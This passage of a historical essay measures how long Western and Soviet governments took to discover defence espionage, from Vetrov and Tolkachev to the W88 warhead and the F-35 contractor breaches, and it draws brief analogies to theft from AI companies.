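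In 1985, four years after the first papers reached Paris, the government was still working out what it had lost. The West had long known about the Soviet collection program, but according to the update, its scale was far greater than the 1982 report indicated.

### Many thefts, one discovery date

The 1985 update lists five Soviet-bloc spies in Western defence work and the years each was active. Oleson credits Vetrov's information with exposing three of them. Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer, gave the KGB information on the Ariane rocket. Manfred Rotsch, head of the planning department at the West German aircraft company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, delivered specifications of the Tornado, a combat aircraft that Britain, West Germany and Italy built together. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, passed on information about anti-aircraft missiles.

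| Spy | Years active | Start to Vetrov's papers (1981) | Start to end of spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourdiol | 1973–83 | 8 years | 10 years |
| Rotsch | 1967–84 | 14 years | 17 years |
| Gerhardt | 1964–83 | 17 years | 19 years |

Gerhardt's place in the table is the least certain. The update lists him as a GRU agent, while Vetrov worked for the KGB, and Oleson's source for the link between them is a newspaper story that he cites through Wikipedia. The table's start dates are the years when each man began spying. Rotsch may not have copied anything about the Tornado in 1967, when the project hardly existed, so the lag for that design was probably shorter than fourteen years.

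Rotsch's lag is six years longer than Bourdiol's because he started six years earlier. Start dates also explain the differences among the spies whom the Soviet telegrams exposed. The table is not evidence that the French company guarded its secrets better than the German one. If Vetrov had contacted Prévost in 1975, soon after Bourdiol began, Bourdiol's lag would have been about two years and Rotsch's about eight. If Vetrov had never contacted him, both men might have carried on spying until they retired.

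A source also cannot reveal what was never in his files. Vetrov's papers included results from the GRU, but the officers he named were from Line X, and Weiss notes that some military intelligence officers escaped exposure. The GRU had filled two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for several important defence industries. Anyone who copies a service's current files is also more likely to find a long-running theft than a brief one, because the long-running theft is more likely to be under way on any given day.

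The victims' own efforts mattered later, when Western services had to accept Vetrov as a source, protect him and follow up his leads. Bourdiol and Rotsch remained active for two or three years after his first delivery, an interval that reflects the work of those services. The two men had already been active for eight and fourteen years before that delivery, and the length of this earlier delay depended mainly on Vetrov's feelings about his employer.

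### Gouzenko and Mitrokhin

The lag was much shorter in the case of Igor Gouzenko, the GRU code clerk whose defection in Ottawa confirmed the Soviet penetration of the atomic project. After his superiors had ordered him home to Moscow, he left the embassy on 5 September 1945 with more than a hundred documents under his clothes. A newspaper and government offices turned him away, and the Canadian police took him in only after Soviet officials had broken into his flat.

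The papers described a source code-named ALEK, who was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory where British and Canadian scientists were doing atomic research. GRU officers had contacted him early in 1945, and that summer he gave them small samples of uranium and a report on the work. Gouzenko defected within about eight months of the first contact in Canada. By later accounts, Nunn May had already passed a secret report to Soviet contacts in Britain in 1942, which would make the lag before discovery about three years. He confessed in February 1946, when the public first heard of the affair, and in May a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

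Nunn May's thefts were discovered quickly because Gouzenko was recalled in the same year as most of the thefts. Gouzenko's papers came from a GRU office in Canada, which did not handle the KGB's sources at Los Alamos.

Vasili Mitrokhin waited far longer to pass on what he knew. He worked in the archive of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate and secretly made notes on its files until he retired in 1984. He first offered the material to the Americans, who did not take it. On 24 March 1992 he walked into a British embassy in one of the Baltic states, and the following month he handed over more than 2,000 typed pages. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000) records that he wanted to do as much damage as possible to the old KGB and the Communist Party elite.

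The evidence existed for at least eight years before any victim saw it, and it might have reached the United States sooner if American officials had believed Mitrokhin. His notes supported many investigations, and The Independent reported that they led to the conviction of Robert Lipka, a former National Security Agency employee. They also showed that by 1975 the KGB had 77 agents and 42 other important contacts in American science and technology. Eleven years after Vetrov's first delivery, the United States was still learning about the program he had exposed.

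Mitrokhin's best-known British case was Melita Norwood, who had worked in the office of a metals research association with a role in Britain's atomic project. The date of her discovery is hard to determine. The Home Secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament that officials had doubts about her in 1945 but cleared her for secret work, then withdrew the clearance in 1951 (Hansard, 1999). MI5, the domestic security service, investigated her extensively in the 1960s and concluded that she had been a spy in the 1940s, but it had no evidence it could use in court. Mitrokhin's notes confirmed the conclusion in 1992.

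Counting from 1945, the lag is about 21 years if MI5's conclusion, which Straw dated to 1966, counts as sound knowledge, and 47 years if it does not. The first figure seems fairer, because evidence can convince an investigator without satisfying a court, as Theodore Hall's case had shown. But Straw described the notes as confirming "suspicions already held", which suggests that some doubt remained. Most historians date Norwood's recruitment to the 1930s, and counting from then would lengthen both figures.

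The public learned her name on 11 September 1999, when she was 87 and *The Times* printed extracts from a book based on the notes. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee, MI5 did not interview her in 1992 because it was protecting Mitrokhin and leads to spies who were still active. It later decided that police action was inappropriate given her age and the time that had passed, and the case then "slipped out of sight" until her name turned up in a draft of the book. MI5 therefore had both its own conclusion and the KGB's confirmation for the last seven of the 54 years between 1945 and the newspaper story.

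### William Bell and a Polish source

An agent inside the other side's service could inform the CIA without defecting. The FBI noticed Jerzy Koryciński, a Polish intelligence officer, in Chicago in the early 1970s, and American intelligence recruited him. The Brush Pass's *On the Mystery of “Caribou,” the CIA’s Secret Agent in Polish Intelligence* (2023) uses Polish files to trace his career. In the mid-1970s he returned to Warsaw to work in the unit that collected science and technology, where he could tell the Americans about Polish spies in the United States.

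One lead concerned William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California. Bell was short of money, and in 1977 he became friends with a neighbour, Marian Zacharski, who sold machinery for a Polish-owned company. Zacharski first asked him for a classified document to prove his credentials. From 1978 Bell photographed reports and carried the film to Polish officers in Switzerland and Austria. In the three years to 1981 the Poles paid him about $110,000 for more than twenty classified reports. These covered the F-15's radar, a hard-to-detect radar for the B-1 and stealth bombers, the Phoenix air-to-air missile and the Patriot air-defence missile.

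The tip did not give the FBI proof. According to an account published by CrimeReads, agents watched Bell and Zacharski for 250 days and gathered hardly any evidence of espionage, while the two men kept carrying documents abroad. Since those 250 days came before Bell's interrogation, the watch must have begun by October 1980. The agents apparently acted when they did because Zacharski had been promoted and was about to move away.

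FBI agents questioned Bell on 23 June 1981. One showed him an article about a Polish diplomat who had defected and let him believe the diplomat had named him. The actual source was someone else, whom the CIA had never identified to the FBI. Bell confessed that afternoon and handed over a notebook listing the documents the Poles had requested. He then wore a recorder to meet Zacharski. The Washington Post's *Polish Spy Sentenced To Life Term in Prison* (1981) reported a life sentence for Zacharski and eight years for Bell.

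Bell's discovery lag was about three years, or about two if measured to the start of the surveillance. It was much shorter than those of Bourdiol and Rotsch because the informant was already in place in Warsaw when Bell started, not because of the security staff at Hughes. John Palevich, the CIA officer who handled Koryciński, said that without a source, Zacharski "would've gotten away with everything". That is easy to believe, because eight months of FBI surveillance had produced little.

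Koryciński also reported that an American businessman had sold Poland secrets about the Minuteman nuclear missile. The businessman was James Harper, an electronics engineer in California, who obtained documents through his girlfriend, later his wife, an employee of a missile-defence contractor. Hoping for immunity, Harper sent a lawyer to the CIA without giving his name. Time's *The FBI cracks a case of missile secrets* reports that the answers he gave through the lawyer matched the informant's report. The FBI identified him by combining the two. The 1985 update dates his spying from 1971 to 1981.

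In mid-1983 Warsaw ordered Koryciński home from a posting in Sweden. He disappeared with his family in August and reached the United States. FBI agents arrested Harper that October. Prosecutors had expected Koryciński to testify against Harper, but the CIA withdrew its cooperation, and they settled for a guilty plea.

### Greg Chung and the Chi Mak investigation

Dongfan "Greg" Chung, an engineer born in China, spied on aircraft and spacecraft designs in California for about two decades before an investigation of another man led the FBI to him. He joined Rockwell, which built the space shuttle and the B-1 bomber, in 1973 and moved to Boeing when it bought Rockwell's aerospace business in 1996. He specialised in calculating the stresses on the shuttle's structure.

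The other man was Chi Mak, an engineer at a company that made electrical equipment for the US Navy. FBI agents arrested him in October 2005, after they caught his brother at Los Angeles airport taking an encrypted disk to China. A jury convicted Mak in 2007 of conspiring to export restricted technical data, and a judge sentenced him to more than 24 years.

Investigators going through Mak's belongings found a letter that Gu Weihao, an official in China's aviation ministry, had written to Chung in May 1987. Gu asked for information on aircraft and the space shuttle and suggested that Chung send it through Mak. In 2006 agents searched Chung's rubbish and found company documents between the pages of newspapers. That September they searched his house and found more than 250,000 pages from Boeing, Rockwell and other companies.

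In 2009 Judge Cormac Carney tried Chung without a jury and convicted him of acting as a Chinese agent and of economic espionage under the 1996 law on trade secrets. The evidence Carney accepted gives several possible starting dates. Chung's correspondence with people in Chinese aviation and engineering went back to 1979. In 1985 he travelled to China to lecture on aircraft and shuttle technology, and in the mid-1980s he sent China engineering manuals, including 24 on the B-1. Carney said Chung had spied for China for more than thirty years. The economic espionage charges concerned the trade secrets he still had in his house in September 2006. In 2010 Carney sentenced him to 15 years and 8 months.

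The discovery lag is best measured from the manuals of 1985, because letters requesting information do not prove that Chung had already copied anything. The search in 2006 came 21 years later. The lag was about 20 years if the letter in Mak's house was already enough to establish the theft, and about 27 years if Chung had supplied designs since 1979.

Those numbers overstate Rockwell's and Boeing's chances of noticing. Chung took home papers that his job entitled him to read, an advantage that insiders at AI companies share, and companies at the time kept few records of what employees did with paper. The letter that exposed him was eighteen years old when agents arrested Mak, and it survived only because Mak had kept it. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone would have investigated Chung if Gu had not recommended Mak as a go-between, or if the FBI had not been investigating Mak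 for unrelated exports.

### Adolf Tolkachev

The Soviet Union was equally slow to notice the theft of its own aircraft designs. Adolf Tolkachev was an engineer at Phazotron, a Moscow design bureau for fighter radars. Farley (2016), in *Tolkachev*, describes him copying and photographing volumes of material on Soviet radar and electronics, and calls his spying some of the most devastating industrial espionage ever.

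Tolkachev first approached the CIA's station chief at a Moscow petrol station in January 1977. The CIA suspected a trap and put him off for about a year. He supplied handwritten notes in 1978 and held his first meeting with a CIA officer on 1 January 1979. TheJournal.ie counts 21 meetings up to 1985. He acted out of hostility to the Soviet regime and, according to David Hoffman's *The Billion Dollar Spy*, wanted to damage it as much as possible.

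He signed secret documents out of the institute's library, took them home at lunchtime, photographed them while the flat was empty and returned them the same afternoon. The library kept a card that he signed for every document. He had borrowed so many that the card could expose him, so the CIA forged a replacement with fewer entries and he swapped the two. The Soviet authorities therefore had a written record of the thefts, but nobody examined it before he removed it.

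In April 1983 the institute's security office asked for a list of everyone with access to information on a fighter's target-recognition system. Tolkachev had just reported on that system to the CIA, so he expected to be arrested and burned his spying equipment. Someone in Moscow seems to have suspected a leak, but the inquiry did not reach him, and he went back to work for the Americans.

The KGB arrested Tolkachev in June 1985. According to *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history based on CIA files, news stories that autumn blamed Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer. The CIA had trained Howard for a posting to Moscow and told him about its operations there. It dismissed him in 1983 after he failed lie-detector tests, and he later sold what he knew to the KGB. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in debt, offered his services to the KGB in April 1985 and also betrayed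 Tolkachev, though Howard had probably done so first.

Tolkachev had supplied the CIA for over seven years by Royden's count, so the Soviet Union took about seven years to discover the theft, or six and a half counting from the first meeting. The length of this lag depended on when the CIA dismissed a trainee and how that trainee reacted. The Soviet Union had strict document controls, a large secret police and an inquiry under way where Tolkachev worked, but it learned his name from an American. Soviet engineers then had to assume that the United States had been studying their fighter radars since the late 1970s, including systems that had not yet entered service.

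## When a copy appears: inferring theft from the other side's weapon

A victim with no intercepted messages, defector or arrested spy may still infer theft from the weapons its rival builds. A weapon suggests theft if it is too similar to the victim's, or if it appears too soon for the rival to have developed it alone. Western observers concluded in 1947 that a new Soviet bomber was a copy, and in the 1990s American officials concluded that China had stolen secrets of a nuclear warhead. American analysts also had grounds to suspect theft when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but they dismissed the suspicion, although Soviet spies had supplied the design.

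### What a resemblance can prove

Similar weapons can have innocent origins. Two teams may solve the same problem independently. The rival may have read a published account, bought the product, or paid for a licence to make it. Physics also narrows the choices, since anyone who wants a powerful warhead to fit in the nose of a missile has few shapes to choose from. A resemblance is evidence of theft only if it would be less likely without one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

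odds of theft after seeing the resemblance = odds before × P(resemblance if stolen) / P(resemblance if not stolen)

Suppose analysts start with a 20% chance that a rival has stolen a design, and expect a stolen design to produce a close resemblance 80% of the time. If independent work would produce the same resemblance 20% of the time, the chance of theft rises to 50%. If physical constraints lead most designers to the same answer, so that independent work would produce it 70% of the time, the chance rises only to 22%. An arbitrary feature, such as a useless bracket in the same place, is much stronger evidence. If theft would reproduce it 80% of the time and independent work 1% of the time, the chance of theft rises to 95%.

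These numbers are invented, and in practice analysts struggle most with the last probability in the formula. To estimate it, they have to judge what the rival's engineers could do unaided, usually with little information. A company trying to recognise a stolen AI model by its behaviour would have the same difficulty. Analysts with a low opinion of the rival's engineers will tend to attribute any good weapon to theft. They may also refuse to believe that the rival could build even a copy.

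### The Tu-4 bomber

On 29 July 1944 an American B-29, the most advanced bomber of the Second World War, made an emergency landing at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Two more landed that November, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, sent the crews home through Iran and kept the aircraft. According to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums, keeping them was quite legal under international law. The US government knew the Soviets had the aircraft and did not press for their return. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, the War Department asked the returning airmen to keep quiet.

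In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 and gave him two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how engineers took one aircraft apart and measured, weighed and photographed every piece. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium to American thicknesses, so the engineers worked out for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. The finished bomber, the Tu-4, was still within 1% of its intended weight. It used Soviet engines, but Soviet industry had built American Wright engines under licence for years, so a resemblance between the two bombers' engines would have been poor evidence of theft.

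A German newspaper reported in November 1946 that the Soviet Union was copying the B-29. Most aviation experts rejected the story because they thought Soviet industry was too backward to do it, although the Soviet government had tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes that same year.

On 3 August 1947, three Soviet bombers flew over an air show near Moscow. Western observers at first took them for the three B-29s that had landed in the Soviet Union in 1944. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version called the Tu-70, and the observers accepted that Soviet factories were building copies. According to Ingenium, Tupolev had made the Tu-70 by joining a new fuselage to the wings and tail of a dismantled B-29. The observers' conclusion was still sound, because they had seen four aircraft and only three B-29s had landed intact.

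The United States therefore recognised the copy three years after the first landing and 26 months after Stalin's order. Unusually, it never doubted the source, because it had always known that the Soviets held the aircraft. The copy was also easier to recognise than most stolen designs, because the whole aircraft was on view, including its outline and proportions.

Even so, seeing the Tu-4 did not alert observers to another leak. According to Air & Space Magazine, Soviet intelligence had manuals, photographs and stolen technical papers on the B-29 before the first one landed in the Soviet Union. The captured aircraft were enough to explain the resemblance, so nobody had reason to look for a spy.

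### The Soviet test of August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and tried to keep the test secret. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The monitoring network had issued 111 earlier alerts, all caused by natural events such as earthquakes. Burr (2009) recounts from declassified records that laboratories analysed the dust and concluded that it came from a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper, a heavy layer around the core. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The network had been running routinely only since that spring, so the Americans might have missed the test if it had happened a year earlier.

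The dust showed which materials the bomb contained but not whose design it used, since Soviet engineers working alone could also have chosen plutonium and uranium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the device was a near copy of the Nagasaki bomb, built from descriptions that Klaus Fuchs had supplied.

The date of the test gave more reason to suspect theft than the dust did. Five days before the explosion, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. At a closed hearing in October, Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets would "stumble on to the very best way" without some help. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, replied that Soviet science was highly proficient. Johnson was right to suspect help, but the early date was weak evidence of it because the CIA's forecast was so poor. The forecast was nearly four years out, and Burr estimates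 that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, so about half the error or more had other causes.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces much of the CIA's failure to its analysts' assumptions about uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a large program. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for Soviet factories to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts still relied on the surveys. They also made no allowance for captured German scientists, the official American account of the bomb project published in 1945, or the great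 advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

American intelligence estimates also did not allow for espionage. In July 1950, more than five months after Klaus Fuchs confessed, a CIA estimate still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. Codebreakers had identified Fuchs from Soviet telegrams in the same weeks as the first Soviet atomic test, but independently of it. If the government had depended on the test for its first warning, it would have come about eight years after Fuchs began spying, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

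### The W88: tests and a document

The W88 is a compact thermonuclear warhead for the American Trident II submarine missile. Between 1992 and 1996, China tested small thermonuclear warheads. Distant instruments can measure an underground explosion well enough to estimate its power, but they can't show the device, so analysts had much less to compare than the observers at the Moscow air show. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*, the tests suggested that China was developing lighter warheads with more power for their weight. American officials doubted that Chinese scientists could have done this alone and suspected theft.

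In 1995 a Chinese informant approached the CIA outside China and handed over a pile of papers. They included a secret Chinese document from 1988 with design information on the W88 and technical information on five other American warheads. According to *China* (Kan, 2006), a report for Congress, the CIA came to believe that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant. China might have wanted to deter the United States by advertising its progress or to provoke a disruptive hunt for spies, or it might have blundered. A rival of China might also have planted the papers.

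The document could be genuine even if the messenger was planted. If it contained correct and secret details of the W88, whoever wrote it had obtained them somehow. But if Chinese intelligence chose which papers to hand over, those papers were a poor guide to what else China had.

Accounts also differ on whether the tests or the document came first. According to the Wisconsin Project (2017), which tracks the spread of weapons, officials discovered the theft when they noticed similarities to the W88 in the test results. A House committee later found that the tests had raised suspicions, which the document then "definitely confirmed". According to press reports that Kan cites, suspicions about the W88 prompted analysts to re-examine the tests. If so, the tests were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the analysts already suspected theft when they went back to them.

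Officials thought the information had leaked between 1984 and 1988, which gives these intervals:

| Event | Date | Time since the estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion from Chinese tests | 1992 | 4–8 years |
| Document reaches the CIA | 1995 | 7–11 years |
| First press reports | January 1999 | 11–15 years |
| Public identification of the source | none | – |

The document is the best candidate for marking when the victim had sound knowledge of the theft, so the discovery lag was seven to eleven years. The lag is a range only because the date of the loss is uncertain.

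### How much did China take?

In 1995 the Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories, asked a group of experienced warhead designers to assess the evidence and consider, among other things, whether China could have made its advances independently. The Bellows report, a Department of Justice review of May 2000, found that the designers had reached concise and limited conclusions. The Energy Department never passed these on to the FBI. Instead, it told the FBI of a much larger loss than the designers had established, and the FBI did not check the claim.

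Other officials disagreed about how much theft had mattered. Kan cites reports that in 1997 a White House official asked the CIA for an alternative assessment, which played down the Energy Department's view that spying was mainly responsible for the leaks at Los Alamos. Critics suspected that the administration wanted to protect its policy of closer relations with China. In April 1999 the intelligence agencies jointly concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including basic design information on the W88, and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. They could not tell whether China had any blueprints.

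In a report released on 25 May 1999, a House committee under Representative Chris Cox found that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every one then deployed on a ballistic missile. The committee believed the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own" and taken it from 1950s technology to modern warheads in a handful of years. It expected China to use the stolen information in its next generation of weapons.

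Critics disputed these findings. Gordon Prather, a nuclear physicist, argued that the Energy Department had declassified so much that China had no need to spy. In December 1999 a group of scholars at Stanford published *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), in which the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky called the allegations of nuclear theft largely unsupported. His main objection was that nobody could tell how much of a new Chinese warhead would come from stolen secrets rather than published work or China's own research. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, replied that nearly all its important findings rested on classified information, which outsiders could not check.

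Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had visited China's weapons laboratories, reported that Chinese scientists told him they had begun work on small warheads in the 1970s but lacked the computers to succeed until a test in September 1992. The Chinese scientists had an obvious interest in claiming the credit, but their account would explain, without any theft, the tests that first made the Americans suspicious. Hecker (2026) also rejects the view that China succeeded mainly by imitation and theft. He knows the Chinese program well but has a stake in the reputation of Los Alamos, where he became director in 1986, partway through the period of the suspected leak.

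China could have obtained secrets about the W88 and still done most of the work itself. A presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 700 documents and interviewing over 100 witnesses. The board rejected both the claim that China had acquired very little and the claim that it had nearly duplicated the W88. It found that most of the laboratory cases supported "plausible inferences — but not irrefutable proof" about who had leaked and how much. The board's view seems the fairest reading of the public evidence.

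### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The FBI opened its W88 investigation in September 1995 and concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. It had some reason to look at him, since in 1982 he had telephoned a man under investigation over the loss of neutron bomb data from another weapons laboratory. The Bellows report agreed that Lee warranted investigation but found that the Energy Department's inquiry had steered the FBI exclusively towards him and his wife, Sylvia. The FBI therefore ignored many other people and places that could have been the source of the leak.

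Lee was still working at Los Alamos in March 1999, when the Energy Department dismissed him days after a newspaper reported the suspected theft. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson admitted that officials did not know the full extent of the damage, according to CNN's *DOE admits nuclear theft* (1999). In December prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, which had not been classified at the time, but did not charge him with espionage.

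Wen Ho Lee spent about nine months in jail without bail. On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, for copying computer files, and the judge apologised to him. The government had found that he mishandled files but never showed that he had given China the W88 design or anything else. His treatment led to complaints of racial profiling.

The FBI had meanwhile restarted its investigation, widening it beyond Los Alamos in April 1999. By October 2000, five years after the document reached the CIA, it was looking mainly at the Pentagon and its contractors. Intelligence agencies had by then concluded that Chinese spies had obtained more secrets about missiles, including the heat shield, than about nuclear warheads, which investigators had first thought were the main loss.

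### Why a copy is a late and unreliable warning

A copy sets a latest possible date for the theft. If a weapon appears in year A, and the rival needs at least b years to build it from a design, the rival must have had the design by year A − b. The victim cannot tell from the weapon how much earlier the theft happened. The Chinese tests suggested only that any theft had happened before 1992, minus some time for building the device. The document was dated 1988, which moved the limit back to that year.

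A victim who relies on seeing the copy must therefore wait at least b years. Tupolev needed 26 months from Stalin's order to the air show, even with complete aircraft to work from, factories across the country, and workers on shifts of 12 to 14 hours every day of the week. With only some of the drawings or a lower priority, he would probably have taken longer. By the time Western observers saw the Tu-4, it was already in production. More than 270 were in service by 1950.

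The rival may also never build or test a recognisable copy. The Wisconsin Project found no sign that China had developed a weapon system from the W88 information. China stopped nuclear testing in July 1996, so a Chinese test could not have alerted Americans to the theft of any warhead design after that date.

Some of the most useful stolen secrets don't make the thief's weapon resemble the victim's. The Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* records the agencies' view that espionage had helped China to "avoid less promising approaches" to warhead design. A laboratory that learns which ideas failed elsewhere can save years and still produce its own design.

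Peter Lee, a physicist whose case was separate from Wen Ho Lee's, visited China in January 1985 and told nuclear scientists there about his classified work at Los Alamos, where he had used lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. He also told them about problems in American simulations of weapons tests. Any benefit would have been to Chinese research methods, which analysts could not have detected by comparing warheads. The FBI began investigating him in 1990, and he admitted the disclosures in December 1997, almost thirteen years after he made them.

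## Breaches of contractors' networks: the F-35 and later intrusion data

A company that keeps its designs in digital files can discover a theft before a copy of the weapon or aircraft appears, because its network can record the theft as it happens. The contractors on the F-35, an American stealth fighter, kept vast numbers of such files. Intruders still copied them for months, perhaps as long as two years, before anyone noticed, and it took far longer to find out what they had taken.

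### When the victims noticed

The public learned of the thefts on 21 April 2009, when *The Wall Street Journal* published *Computer Spies Breach Fighter-Jet Project* by Gorman, Cole and Dreazen. The article cited six current and former officials who confirmed that intruders had repeatedly broken into the F-35 program. Its sources said that the intruders had been inside computer systems linked to the aircraft since at least 2007, and that investigators were still finding evidence of break-ins in 2008. The intruders had entered through the networks of two or three contractors and copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics.

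The journalist Shane Harris dates the start of the raids slightly earlier, to late 2006. In his 2014 book *@War*, excerpted by the news outlet The World, he writes that the intruders worked for months before anyone noticed. The Air Force then knew that someone had stolen F-35 data and that it had not come from a military computer, but not which company had lost it. The source could have been Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor; its main partners, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems; or any of more than a thousand other firms.

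The Air Force sent a former military hacker to Lockheed to investigate. The company's lawyers met him and gave him a new laptop that had never been connected to Lockheed's network, so it held no trace of an intruder. Harris suggests that the company feared what a thorough search would reveal to its shareholders and its biggest customer, which is plausible but is his inference. After angry generals demanded cooperation, investigators spent several months searching the networks of Lockheed and other contractors. They found that Lockheed's network had been breached repeatedly, though they could not say how many times. They also found more victims among subcontractors in several countries.

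A senior defence official told the Associated Press in April 2009 that the breach had happened "nearly two years ago", which means mid-2007. All these accounts are clearer about when the break-ins happened than about when they were discovered. If the break-ins began in late 2006 and officials noticed them in 2007, discovery took between a few months and about a year. If officials had only suspicions until the discoveries of 2008, it could have taken two years. The shorter lag seems more likely, because Harris writes that more than a year later investigators were still finding breaches they had missed, and the *Journal* dates such discoveries to 2008.

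People who were actively looking for those breaches had missed them, although the intruders do not seem to have been especially stealthy. According to Harris, some officials marvelled at how little care they took to hide. Investigators concluded that the intruders had first targeted a different classified program and then switched to the F-35, perhaps because so much information about it was unprotected on company networks.

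### What officials said in public

The first official responses in 2009 were denials. International Business Times' *Lockheed says F-35 classified data not breached*, a Reuters report, quotes Pentagon spokesman Bryan Whitman as saying he was unaware of "any specific concerns". Bruce Tanner, Lockheed's chief financial officer, said on an earnings call that the *Journal* was wrong to report successful attacks on the F-35 program, and that "to our knowledge" nobody had ever breached classified information. The *Journal* stood by its story. Northrop Grumman and BAE referred questions to Lockheed.

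The official who spoke to the Associated Press confirmed a breach the same day but said it had not compromised classified information. As Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program* points out, the *Journal* and Lockheed could both have been right, because an intruder can copy a great deal of valuable material without taking anything formally classified. Four years later Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisitions, told a Senate hearing that thieves were taking a lot of unclassified information. He said this was a major problem because it reduced the cost and time that adversaries needed for their own designs, according to The Conversation.

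Later on the day of the *Journal* story, the Pentagon stopped denying the breach and said that it did not comment on alleged or actual intrusions, because an answer might help an attacker. If a victim lists the break-ins it knows about, the intruder learns which ones the victim has missed. The policy is reasonable, but it makes official statements from the time nearly useless for dating a discovery, because a spokesman who says he is unaware of a theft may be right, uninformed, or protecting an investigation.

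BAE's case shows that even a formal finding can be unreliable. In March 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that unauthorised access to BAE's facilities and computers might have compromised F-35 technology. That October the office withdrew the finding for lack of evidence. The Sunday Times' *Chinese steal F-35 secrets from BAE* (March 2012) reported that Chinese hackers had taken vast amounts of F-35 data from the company, and that British intelligence had kept the details secret since the attack came to light nearly three years earlier. A BAE executive had told guests at a private dinner that the attacks went on for 18 months.

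If those 18 months ended with the discovery in 2009, they began around the end of 2007, and the intruders were inside BAE's network when the inspector general withdrew the warning. The evidence for this is thin, because the newspaper relied on a dinner guest's memory of what the executive said, BAE would not comment, and the inspector general may have meant some other kind of access. The office was right to withdraw a claim it could not support, but a reader in October 2008 could easily have taken the withdrawal to mean that BAE was safe, rather than that the evidence was insufficient.

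### Why nobody could list the stolen files

The F-35 intruders installed software that encrypted the data as they stole it, so investigators could not tell exactly what had been taken, Gorman and colleagues reported. Equipment at the edge of a contractor's network can record when data left, where it went and how many bytes were sent. But without the encryption key, the company cannot tell from those bytes whether the intruder took, for example, a drawing of the landing gear. Investigators can add up the bytes, which may be how officials arrived at "several terabytes", but they cannot turn the total into a list of files.

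Intruders can also delay the first warning by encrypting the data they steal. A company may scan outgoing data for project names or export-control markings, but the scan will find neither in encrypted files.

Investigators can also look for records inside the network of which account opened which file, but these help only if the company kept them and the intruder did not alter them. In the F-35 case, investigators would have needed them from every firm that held part of the design. The Air Force had no equivalent of the signed library card that listed the documents Adolf Tolkachev borrowed in Moscow.

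Officials said the intruders had not reached the most sensitive material, because files on the aircraft's most vital systems, such as flight controls and sensors, were physically isolated from the internet. The inference was sensible, but nobody had checked it against a list of stolen files. It also would not hold if any contractor had left a copy of an isolated file on an ordinary office computer.

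In January 2015 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published secret NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, had taken in 2013. One slide listed military data that China had stolen. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the data included design information on several types of radar module used in the F-35, and drawings that showed how the engine cools its gases and gives off less heat. Radar is a sensor, so the slide fits poorly with the assurances of 2009, but both could be true if the stolen files were less sensitive than the plans on the isolated computers. The Conversation notes that the slide's markings indicate how secret the slide itself was, so they don't establish how secret the stolen files were.

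The slide's total of 50 terabytes covers all the systems China had compromised, including the B-2 bomber and the F-22 fighter, so it is not comparable to the several terabytes that officials had mentioned for the F-35 alone.

The slide has no date. Snowden took the documents in 2013, so the NSA must have compiled its list by then. *The Washington Post* had reported in May 2013 that hackers had compromised more than two dozen weapon systems, including the F-35, but the name of an aircraft on a list says nothing about which parts of its design are gone. Measured from the first break-ins, the F-35 case therefore has several very different lags:

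| Event | Time since the first break-ins (late 2006 or 2007) |
|---|---|
| Victims notice the theft | a few months to about two years |
| Public learns of the theft (April 2009) | about two years |
| NSA has a list of stolen F-35 data (2013 at the latest) | up to about seven years |
| Public sees part of the list (January 2015) | about eight years |

The delay in the third row is a maximum, because the NSA may have known of the theft years earlier. It may also have learned the extent of the theft from the thieves' networks rather than from the contractors. The published documents describe how the agency got into the networks of foreign intelligence services and copied what they had collected from others. In late October 2009 it penetrated a machine linked to the Chinese army's electronic intelligence department. The Free Beacon's account does not connect that operation with the F-35 list.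 If they were connected, the Americans learned what they had lost by reading the other side's records, much as they had with the Soviet telegrams of the 1940s and Vladimir Vetrov's papers in 1981.

### Su Bin, an Australian subcontractor and Lockheed in 2011

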